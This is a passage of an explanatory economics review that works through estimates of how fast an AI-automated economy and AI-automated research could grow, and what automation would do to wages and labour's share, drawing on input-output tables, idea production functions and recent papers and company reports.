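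where x lists each industry's output. Per dollar of output, U lists the materials that each industry uses up, W the equipment and buildings it must replace each year, and B the equipment and buildings it needs in place. The equation says that output covers materials, replacement and growth, with nothing left for consumption. Binder also added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, because private industry depends on them.

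He added industries for robots and computing to replace workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all the time, so it replaces about four people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers. The inputs for making robots are a mixture of those for making machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

Binder's growth rates are continuously compounded, so his rate of 0.61 means growth of 84% over a year. The table converts his results to yearly growth. Each row includes the costs and delays in the rows above it. The last column assumes that plants run day and night, as they might in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

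| What the calculation includes | Current operating hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 67% | 101% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% | 80% |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26% | 38% |

These figures include a revision of 9 May 2026, when Binder adjusted the robot and computing industries to make them more realistic. He said this moderately reduced growth. The free-labour rates include neither industry, so the revision could affect only the rows below them.

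Even the lowest figure, 26%, is far above recent growth of about 3%, though it is just short of the 30% that many forecasters call explosive. The result also holds outside the United States, where coarser data give free-labour rates from 48% in Germany to 97% in France. This range excludes Britain, where the capital data look faulty, and Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* that automated infrastructure could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology.

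In the calculation, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up almost a fifth. An estimate based on a single K misses this change in what the economy produces. US output was about $20 trillion in 2017, and Binder puts the country's fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. With 5% depreciation and all output reinvested, the AK formula gives growth of about 42% over a year, half the 84% that Binder finds for free labour. K is too large for this purpose because it includes houses, shops and hospitals, which machines would not need to make more machines.

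### How firm the estimate is

In Binder's (2026) own series, making robots and chips ten times as expensive cuts growth from 75% to 39% at current operating hours. He nevertheless writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a cost increase of this size would not significantly affect growth.

The uncertainty about computing is also much wider than tenfold. Binder's figures imply about $3,300 of computing equipment per worker, compared with $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's model and $1 million in *GATE* for the hardest tasks. Binder relies on an estimate of the brain's computation whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At $1 million, replacing a worker who costs $70,000 a year would require equipment worth more than 14 years of that worker's pay, and growth would be slow until chips or AI software improved. A physical estimate of growth is therefore no more reliable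 than the estimate of how much computation a job needs.

The capital data also probably make growth look too fast. They are net of depreciation, so a lathe halfway through its life may be counted at half its original value even if it still cuts as much metal as a new one. An economy that doubles every year would have almost entirely new machines, so the data understate how much new equipment it would need. If the average machine in the data has lost a third of its value but none of its capacity, new capacity costs 1.5 times as much as Binder assumes. The free-labour rate then falls from 84% to about 50%.

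Binder must also assume that machines can do every job in the industries that matter for growth, mainly manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. People could still work as doctors and babysitters, as Rebelo's condition allows. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. At the 80% growth rate in the table, that would take about five years. He expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then, but the input–output tables provide no evidence for this.

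### Changing prices and merging goods

The tables are in dollars, so the Cambridge critique may apply after all. If a machine costs $1 and a chip costs $5 in the two-good economy, the table of stocks becomes the following.

| Stock needed | To make $1 of machines a year | To make $1 of chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $1 | $0.40 |
| Chips | $5 | $1 |

The eigenvalues now satisfy (1 − λ)² = 5 × 0.40 = 2, as before, so growth is still 41.4%. A higher price for chips raises the recorded cost of chips used and the recorded value of chips produced by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. They cancel for any number of goods and any set of prices, provided each good has the same price wherever it appears. Binder's growth rate therefore doesn't depend on whether 2017 prices were competitive or would stay the same after automation.

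Merging different goods into one sector makes the calculated growth rate depend on prices again, which keeping the recipes separate had avoided. It can make growth look faster or slower. Suppose the two-good economy currently makes 80 machines and 10 chips a year, using 100 machines and 90 chips. A statistician who merges the two industries divides the value of total output by the value of total capital. If both goods cost $1, the result is 90/190, or 47%. If a chip costs $5 and a machine still costs $1, it is 130/550, or 24%. The true maximum is 41% in both cases, because the recipes are the same.

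In practice the error seems moderate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 71 sectors instead of 398, and the free-labour rate falls from 84% to 77%. With plants running day and night and the cost of robots and computing included, the rate falls from 120% to 103%. But even in the 398-industry version, the capital figures, which matter most here, contain many small aggregates. Official data on the amount of capital cover only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gave every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output.

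Averaging products into a sector can also hide a bottleneck. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the growth of the whole economy is limited by each sector's payback time, which is the time its capital needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it uses indirectly. If the payback time is two years, the economy cannot keep growing by more than 50% a year. An essential machine with a long payback time may not show up in its sector's average. The equipment that prints the most advanced chips is an obvious candidate. Binder doubts that chips would hold back long-run growth, because they are a small part of the capital required, but he has not studied the industry in detail.

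### Land, minerals and energy

Von Neumann assumed unlimited land, and Binder's data cover only buildings and equipment. With fixed recipes, land has no effect on growth until it runs out. If automated industry started on 1% of the land it could use and doubled every 1.2 years, it would be using all of it in about eight years. In the Cobb-Douglas models that Trammell and Korinek survey, by contrast, scarce land slows growth from the beginning.

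Binder assumes that mining needs more capital as ores get poorer, because halving an ore's metal content doubles the rock that must be dug up and crushed for each tonne of metal. He estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal is dispersed through the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though, and iron is plentiful. Poorer ores would have little effect on growth over the first few doublings of the economy because mining is a small part of it.

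Energy is a more serious limit. Binder calculates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that producers can still recover. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than producers can recover, so it would have to use other fuels or electricity. The table gives his estimates for different energy supplies, assuming plants run day and night and excluding construction delays.

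| Energy supply | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Today's fossil fuels at current costs | 120% |
| Oil and gas need five times the capital | 79% |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 65% |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 57% |

The solar estimate is optimistic, because four hours of batteries would not supply a factory through a long winter night. His main results also allow too little for the switch from fossil fuels to nuclear or solar power. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels reduces growth from 120% to 101%, but his own figures for nuclear or solar power imply a much larger fall. Energy costs could therefore roughly halve yearly growth, even before counting any delays, although growth would still be many times faster than today's.

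### Construction delays and consumption

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because it could have used the materials in a half-built factory to make other things. Suppose every machine and chip in the two-good economy takes an extra year to install. If nothing wears out, the growth rate satisfies g(1 + g) = 0.414, which gives about 31% instead of 41%. Halving the stocks needed for each good would double growth to 83% without the delay, but raise it only to 54% with it.

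Binder's calculation uses an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. His average is shorter than the building time because materials delivered near the end of construction are tied up only briefly. If the average delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth with plants running day and night would fall from 120% to 58%. Measured capital already includes some interest for construction time, at today's low rates, so the capital total depends on the interest rate, which is the Cambridge problem. Binder's adjustment replaces today's rate with the much higher return that an automated economy could earn.

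All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has too few factories that make machinery. In the second part of his series, Binder assumed that consumption never falls below its present level and calculated how quickly the mix could change. If the economy reinvests up to half its output and new capital takes half a year to become productive, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. A forecast that applied the maximum rate from the first day of full automation would predict growth several years too early.

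Consumption slows growth. If people consumed half of each year's new goods in the two-good economy, growth would fall from 41% to 21%. The tables don't show how much people will choose to consume, but Binder expects competition to keep investment high, because after two years a country that reinvests everything would have about twice the output of an initially equal rival that reinvests half. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because any von Neumann calculation gives a maximum growth rate, and how much people actually invest depends on politics, law and taste.

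### Recipes that change

The calculation can include several recipes for the same good. Adding another can never lower the maximum growth rate, since nobody has to use it. The calculation also assumes constant returns, which may be wrong in either direction. Larger factories often cost less per unit of output, while mining costs more as the best deposits run out.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asked how much faster growth would be if firms chose recipes suited to cheap robot labour. Firms could do without offices and personnel departments, run every plant more like the best ones, and build equipment that is cheaper but wears out sooner. When the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage over a shorter-lived one, because for most of its working life it is a tiny part of the total stock of equipment.

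Old methods could also become useful again. The maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because American firms have steadily adopted methods that save labour but need more capital per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill, with many workers and little machinery, might be a better model for an economy of cheap robots than a modern mill. Returning to such methods would be the ordinary textbook response to cheap labour and expensive capital, not the reswitching in Samuelson's example.

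With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is much less secure than the estimate from fixed 2017 recipes. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their predecessors, and some of those comparisons rely on price indices instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours. One of his calculations also uses a CES function for capital and labour. Economists estimated its σ from small wage differences between plants, but he applies it to a fall of about 92% in the cost of labour, so that part of the forecast again assumes that σ stays constant far outside the range of the data.

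## Whether automated research still makes growth accelerate

The growth rates in von Neumann's calculation stay constant because the recipes don't change. If researchers keep finding recipes that use fewer machines and chips for each good, growth accelerates, and we can show this without adding up capital into a single total. But improvements usually become harder to find, so automated research can sustain the acceleration only if it expands fast enough to compensate.

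### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the growth of technology from the effort that goes into it. Most AI models use a version that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of technology halves its growth rate, so research effort must also double to keep that rate steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

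When machines do the research, better technology can supply the extra effort. Suppose a software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as technology improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is less than β.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and technology starts out growing 10% a year. If β is 0.5, technology takes about six years to double, and each later doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. Growth is then hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings within 20 years. If β is 1.5, growth falls to 7% after the first doubling and 5% after the second, even though machines do all the research.

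This result depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so modellers often set λ to 1. In a period of steady progress, β then equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology.

### Four feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply this function to a network of research sectors that help one another. AI labour is hardware multiplied by software, meaning the computing capacity of the world's chips times the work that software gets out of each operation. AI labour can make goods, improve software, improve hardware, or improve technology in the rest of the economy. If AI does fractions fY, fS, fH and fA of the tasks in these four activities, the growth rate keeps rising when

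fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1,

where 1 − α is labour's share of income.

Each term measures how much AI labour a 1% increase in AI labour eventually adds through one activity.

- **Goods:** output rises by fY%, and part of it pays for more chips.
- **Software research:** effort rises by fS%, which eventually improves software by fS/βS%.
- **Hardware research:** effort rises by fH%, which eventually gives fH/βH% more computing capacity per dollar.
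- **Other research:** general technology improves by fA/βA%. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output further, and dividing by 1 − α accounts for this.

If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each increase in AI labour produces a larger one, and growth accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues set βS at 1, βH at 0.2, βA at 3.1 and labour's share at 0.6. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.54f, so growth accelerates once f passes 13%. The threshold is 17% if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only in hardware research. Fully automating software research alone brings the left side to exactly 1, so growth would be constant and would not accelerate. Automating only research in the rest of the economy could not make growth accelerate, because that term cannot exceed 0.54.

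The condition shows whether growth accelerates but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent AI trends. When machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the simulated economy reaches infinite output within six years. In the formula, software research contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0.33.

### Where the estimates come from

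The values for hardware and general technology match estimates that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. They found that research effort on computer chips doubled about every ten years while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two, which gives a β of 0.2. For the whole American economy, they measured technology by TFP and got a β of 3.1. Estimates for software come from measuring how much less computing a newer program needs to reach the same result.

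| Activity | Contribution if AI did every task | Share of the total | Evidence for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 66% | Transistor counts |
| Software research | 1.00 | 13% | Computing needed for a given result |
| Making goods | 1.00 | 13% | Assumed link from output to chips |
| Other research | 0.54 | 7% | TFP and labour's share |

Only the last row depends on TFP, which comes from an aggregate production function and is open to the accounting critique. That row hardly matters, because dropping it raises the threshold for automation everywhere only from 13% to 14%.

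Hardware research contributes two thirds of the total, so the result is most sensitive to βH. Transistors can be counted, but their number is only one measure of a chip. In the Epoch AI data up to 2023, memory bandwidth improved only a little over half as fast as arithmetic speed. If bandwidth limits the work that AI researchers can do, hardware has improved more slowly for the same research effort, and βH is about 0.36 instead of 0.2. The thresholds then rise to 19% for automation everywhere, 26% for software and hardware research, and 36% for hardware research alone. These are still low, but chips may not keep responding to research as they did during decades of shrinking transistors.

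The uncertainty is wider for software. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates in which the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, depending on the scale of the models and the parts of training included. They also report that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold. If research effort tripled every year, βS would be 2.7 at a factor of 1.5, 1 at a factor of 3, and 0.5 at a factor of 10. The six-year scenario depends on βS. With βS at 1.5, the left side of the condition is 0.99 and growth does not accelerate.

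### The totals that remain in the condition

The condition uses only exponents and fractions, so it does not depend on the units of capital. Counting chips in thousands instead of one at a time changes δ but not β. A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues does not depend on units either, although it uses Epoch AI's capability index, which has no natural zero. They multiply the gain in research productivity per index point by the number of points gained from better algorithms, so the points cancel.

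Unlike changing the units, combining different inputs into one total is not harmless. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which puts laboratories, instruments and people into one total. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments in the same way. They acknowledge that this assumes every kind of input interacts with existing ideas in the same way, which is a form of separability. They weight each input's growth by its share of spending, a good approximation for small changes. They also note that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

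Treating software as a single stock can also hide bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half of the computation, unlimited progress on that part can at most double the program's efficiency. Research would speed up for a while and then stall. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

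Faster software research does not necessarily speed up the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce most economic output. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lag, for example because data on ordinary work are scarce. Davidson and colleagues use a single quantity of AI labour for both kinds of work in their formula.

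The assumption with the largest effect is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by a percentage equal to the fraction of tasks AI does, however abundant AI labour becomes. If AI does 20% of hardware research, the increase is 0.2%, which is just enough for growth to accelerate. If σ is below 1, the effect shrinks as AI labour becomes more abundant. For example, if σ is 0.5 and each AI task initially gets as much labour as each human task, then after AI labour increases tenfold, another 1% raises research effort by only 0.024%. The hardware term falls from 1 to 0.12, and growth slows unless AI takes over more tasks.

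### Can researchers do without more computing?

AI researchers need computers both to run on and for their experiments. If ideas and experiments are gross complements, millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software research could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. If σ between research computing and researchers is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, research accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves, in which case human researchers alone could have started an explosion.

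Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they measured computing in operations, the estimate was 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

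Both estimates describe the same companies buying the same chips, but one measures computing in operations and the other in full-sized experiments. The choice of unit matters because the number of operations in a full-sized experiment keeps rising. An operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if the two were substitutes. But their largest models grew faster than operations got cheaper, so a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's time. At those prices, companies would shift their spending towards computing if experiments and researchers were complements.

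The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing each company used to train its models. That fraction comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed. The assumption also means that the number of full-sized experiments never changes. It puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, which helps to explain why that regression accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

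The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They say the results are similar in all their checks, but σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different measure of computing costs. The lower value would make computing and researchers mild complements.

If small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, AI systems doing research can design and select those experiments more carefully and need fewer chips. Purchases made when people did the research are weak evidence about this.

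### When some research still needs people

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up a research project with a fixed budget. He divides research into tasks that are all necessary, some done by machines and the rest by people. A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If that share is a third, making machines 1% more productive speeds up research by a third of 1%.

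For large improvements, the result depends on σ between research tasks. The table gives Jones's results for σ = 0.5, with machines initially receiving a third of spending.

| What AI achieves | Speed of research, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Unlimited productivity at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| The same, and it takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
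| The same, and it takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 80%, machines need to be only ten times as productive as they are now to reach the same acceleration. By the same formula, unlimited AI that takes over 13% of human tasks makes research about three times as fast, with no further acceleration after that. Davidson and colleagues find ever-accelerating growth at 13% because, with σ at 1, abundant AI labour in some tasks can always make up for a shortage of people in others.

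Jones bases his σ of 0.5 on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the contributions of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared people, not machines, so it supports the claim that research has strong bottlenecks but does not measure the one that arises when machines do part of the work. He also argues more directly from experience that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He thinks AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously because nearly all of the work is thinking, but drug development and particle physics much less because they depend on experiments. Slow fields would also hold back the whole economy through Baumol's cost disease.

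Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. As in Jones and Tonetti's model of production, automation concentrates people on ever fewer tasks, so research can keep accelerating even though some tasks are always left for people to do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast is fast enough for software research with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises the work done per chip by η% and reduces the fraction of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Growth accelerates if both

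λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

The first inequality is about efficiency and the second about capability, and a gain in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. Automating more tasks without getting more AI labour from each chip spreads the same computing more thinly. If AI gains no new abilities, extra AI labour piles up in tasks that machines already do well.

Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. His central value is 3.45 for the capability ratio (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency ratio (0.45 to 2.52). Research accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations. The efficiency ratio was the smaller of the two in 80% of them, so bottlenecks from human tasks usually did not decide the outcome. The central efficiency value is close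 to what Davidson and colleagues assume, since a βS of 1 corresponds to a ratio of 1.

The 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing for experiments, which would matter a great deal if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. On the other hand, he holds hardware fixed, which excludes the strongest feedback loop in Davidson and colleagues' model.

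His model also assumes that each improvement in AI removes the same percentage of the remaining human tasks, and that no task is permanently beyond machines. If some tasks were, the acceleration would eventually stop, but perhaps only after an enormous increase in research. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research effort could still rise to about 370 times what the human researchers supply if humans always had to do 10% of tasks, and to about 130,000 times if they had to do 1%.

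### Limits to working in parallel

Even with unlimited computing power and no tasks left for humans, a million researchers may not be able to work on one problem at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team doing identical research adds no new ideas. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and put the results together. The standard idea production function instead implies that enough researchers can make technology improve at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose productivity cannot be doubled in ten minutes by any number of engineers, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can start on the next.

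Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. The outcome after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises.

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result is unchanged.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later.
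- If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, but he notes that copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He adds that AI can speed up research by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but he doesn't think the usual evidence is enough to show that it will or to predict when.

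Delays have a similar effect on the predicted date. Suppose every improvement takes at least a month to increase the supply of AI researchers, because somebody has to train a model or build chips first. During that month, research effort depends only on earlier improvements, and with a positive β that effort cannot make technology infinite. Growth can still accelerate every month, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Predictions of a singularity in a given year therefore depend on treating all feedback as instantaneous. In practice, the delay matters most for hardware, because a better design is useful only after a factory has made the chips.

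### How much research AI already does

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the software loop directly. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This suggests that the loop has been getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain acceleration. The evidence for this rough estimate is weak because AI companies do not publish their spending on the main research inputs.

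The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which reports how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

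These figures are good evidence that agents are taking on longer work and succeeding more often. But the 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers delegated, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It is not the fraction of research that AI does, so it should not be used in the formula of Davidson and colleagues. At that rate, agents complete about 18 of every 100 research tasks alone if researchers delegate 40 of them, and about 5 if researchers delegate 10. The rate could even fall as AI becomes more useful, because researchers would start delegating harder work.

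The tasks that researchers keep may also be the bottlenecks. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents wrote, and that people still set priorities and judged results. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI said that humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but running time does not measure how much human work they replaced.

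Spending would be a better guide. In the condition for acceleration, f is the percentage gain in research from 1% more AI labour. Benjamin Jones's result for small improvements implies that f equals AI labour's share of a laboratory's budget, if the laboratory divides that budget efficiently. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. If a researcher costs $5,000 a day, AI accounts for about 11% of the combined cost. If each researcher also uses $10,000 of computing a day for experiments, AI's share is about 4%. Either figure would apply only to software research at one company. Most of the strength of Davidson and colleagues' result comes from hardware research, and estimating f there would require similar numbers from chip designers and manufacturers.

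## What happens to predictions about wages, profits and interest

Even a correct growth forecast doesn't show who receives the extra income. To predict that, AI growth models assume that each factor earns its marginal product, as it would under competition. Choosing F(K, L) therefore also determines the wage, labour's share and the interest rate, which is capital's marginal product minus depreciation.

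A worker can have a marginal product in a model that lists every machine separately, so marginal products do not require a capital total. The problem comes from calculating the wage using only the total, K, instead of that list.

### Why wages depend on the kind of capital

With constant returns to scale and only two inputs, capital and labour, more capital can never lower the wage. Trammell and Korinek derive this from the fact that payments to capital and labour use up all output. An extra unit of capital earns what it adds to output, but it also lowers the return on existing capital, and labour receives whatever existing capital loses.

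The result no longer holds with two kinds of capital. Suppose output is T^(1/3) × (N + B)^(2/3), where T is the number of tools, N the number of people and B the number of robots that do the same work as people. Suppose also that a robot costs as much as a tool.

| Stocks | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 100 tools | 100 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 100 people, 200 tools | 126 | 0.84 | 67% |
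| 100 people, 100 tools, 100 robots | 159 | 0.53 | 33% |

Capital doubles and output rises in both the second and third rows, but the wage rises by 26% with more tools and falls by 21% with robots. A forecast based on total capital would therefore get the direction of output right but could get the direction of wages wrong. If investors later doubled the number of tools as well as adding robots, the wage would return to 0.67. Trammell and Korinek compare such robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up.

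### Korinek and Suh's race

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study wages during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do harder and harder tasks. They also assume that tasks are gross complements and that any unit of K can do any automated task as well as a worker can.

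Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. A worker earns more than a unit of capital does as long as K/Φ, the capital per automated task, exceeds L/(1 − Φ), the labour per human task. Otherwise some workers do automated tasks too, capital and labour are interchangeable, and a worker earns only A, the output of one unit of capital.

If the capital stock is fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. With ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, the wage peaks when machines do a little over 80% of tasks, and it has fallen by about 85% when they do 91% of tasks. More capital can prevent the fall, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. With Korinek and Suh's main parameters, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, and their formulas give the following results.

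| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse to A |

At 12%, output grows faster than wages, so labour's share tends to zero. (The paper's proposition says it tends to one, but this contradicts the paper's own proof.)

The 18% threshold assumes that people save 56% of output. At the 27% world saving rate that Epoch AI cites, capital would grow by only 3.5% a year, and wages would collapse if machines took over more than 3.5% of the remaining tasks each year. Who saves also matters. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation may reduce wages, and savings from wages help to pay for automation. They define "breakaway" as the point where saving by the owners of machines and AI can pay for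 further automation.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise slightly before collapsing if full automation arrives within 20 years, and collapse after about three years if it arrives within five. If AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine. When the model includes minerals that are in fixed supply and receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks are never automated.

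The size of the wage collapse depends on how the model measures capital. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage ends 64% below its initial level because one unit of K replaces one worker, and the economy starts with 4.6 units per worker. Trammell and Korinek show that data on output and factor shares do not determine the final wage. With σ = 0.5, a modeller could triple both the weight on human tasks and people's productivity at them without changing the fit to past data, but the predicted wage after full automation would be nine times as high.

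Korinek and Suh also try a version in which compute is useful only for the tasks it was built for. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the necessary compute does not yet exist. Wages fall as firms build it and replace people, then rise again once machines have taken over all the new tasks. Until firms have built enough, which Korinek and Suh say may take a long time, compute earns more than other capital, so the economy has two returns on capital instead of the simpler model's one.

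### Restrepo's economy after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) replaces K with a single stock of compute. People and compute are perfect substitutes within each kind of work, but some kinds need far more compute than others. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which the economy can grow without. Once compute is abundant, machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, and output grows in line with compute. A worker then earns at most the value of the compute needed to do the same job. Since this limit stays fixed while output grows, labour's share of income tends to zero.

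Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall to zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the low end of that range, compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match eight billion brains. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that physical work may need much more compute than cognitive work. In that paper, labour's share stays near a half for a long period before reaching zero by year 100.

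No employer will pay a worker more than the yearly cost of machines that do the job equally well. This limit on wages applies to any kind of machine, so it does not require a single stock of compute. But the limit depends on the interest rate. If the machines cost $100,000 and lose a fifth of their value each year, the limit is $24,000 a year at 4% interest and $50,000 at 30%.

Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high after AGI as in an economy without automation. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods in the old way. With constant returns, they would produce as much per person as workers did before automation. A competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so moving them cannot raise total output. Their work outside the zone must therefore be worth at least what they could produce inside it.

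The argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if the zone also needs land, it must outbid the AI economy for that land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an unautomated economy does not show that today's workers would gain. The zone's workers would also need tools, and borrowing to buy them could cost much more than it does now.

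### Robot Arithmetic

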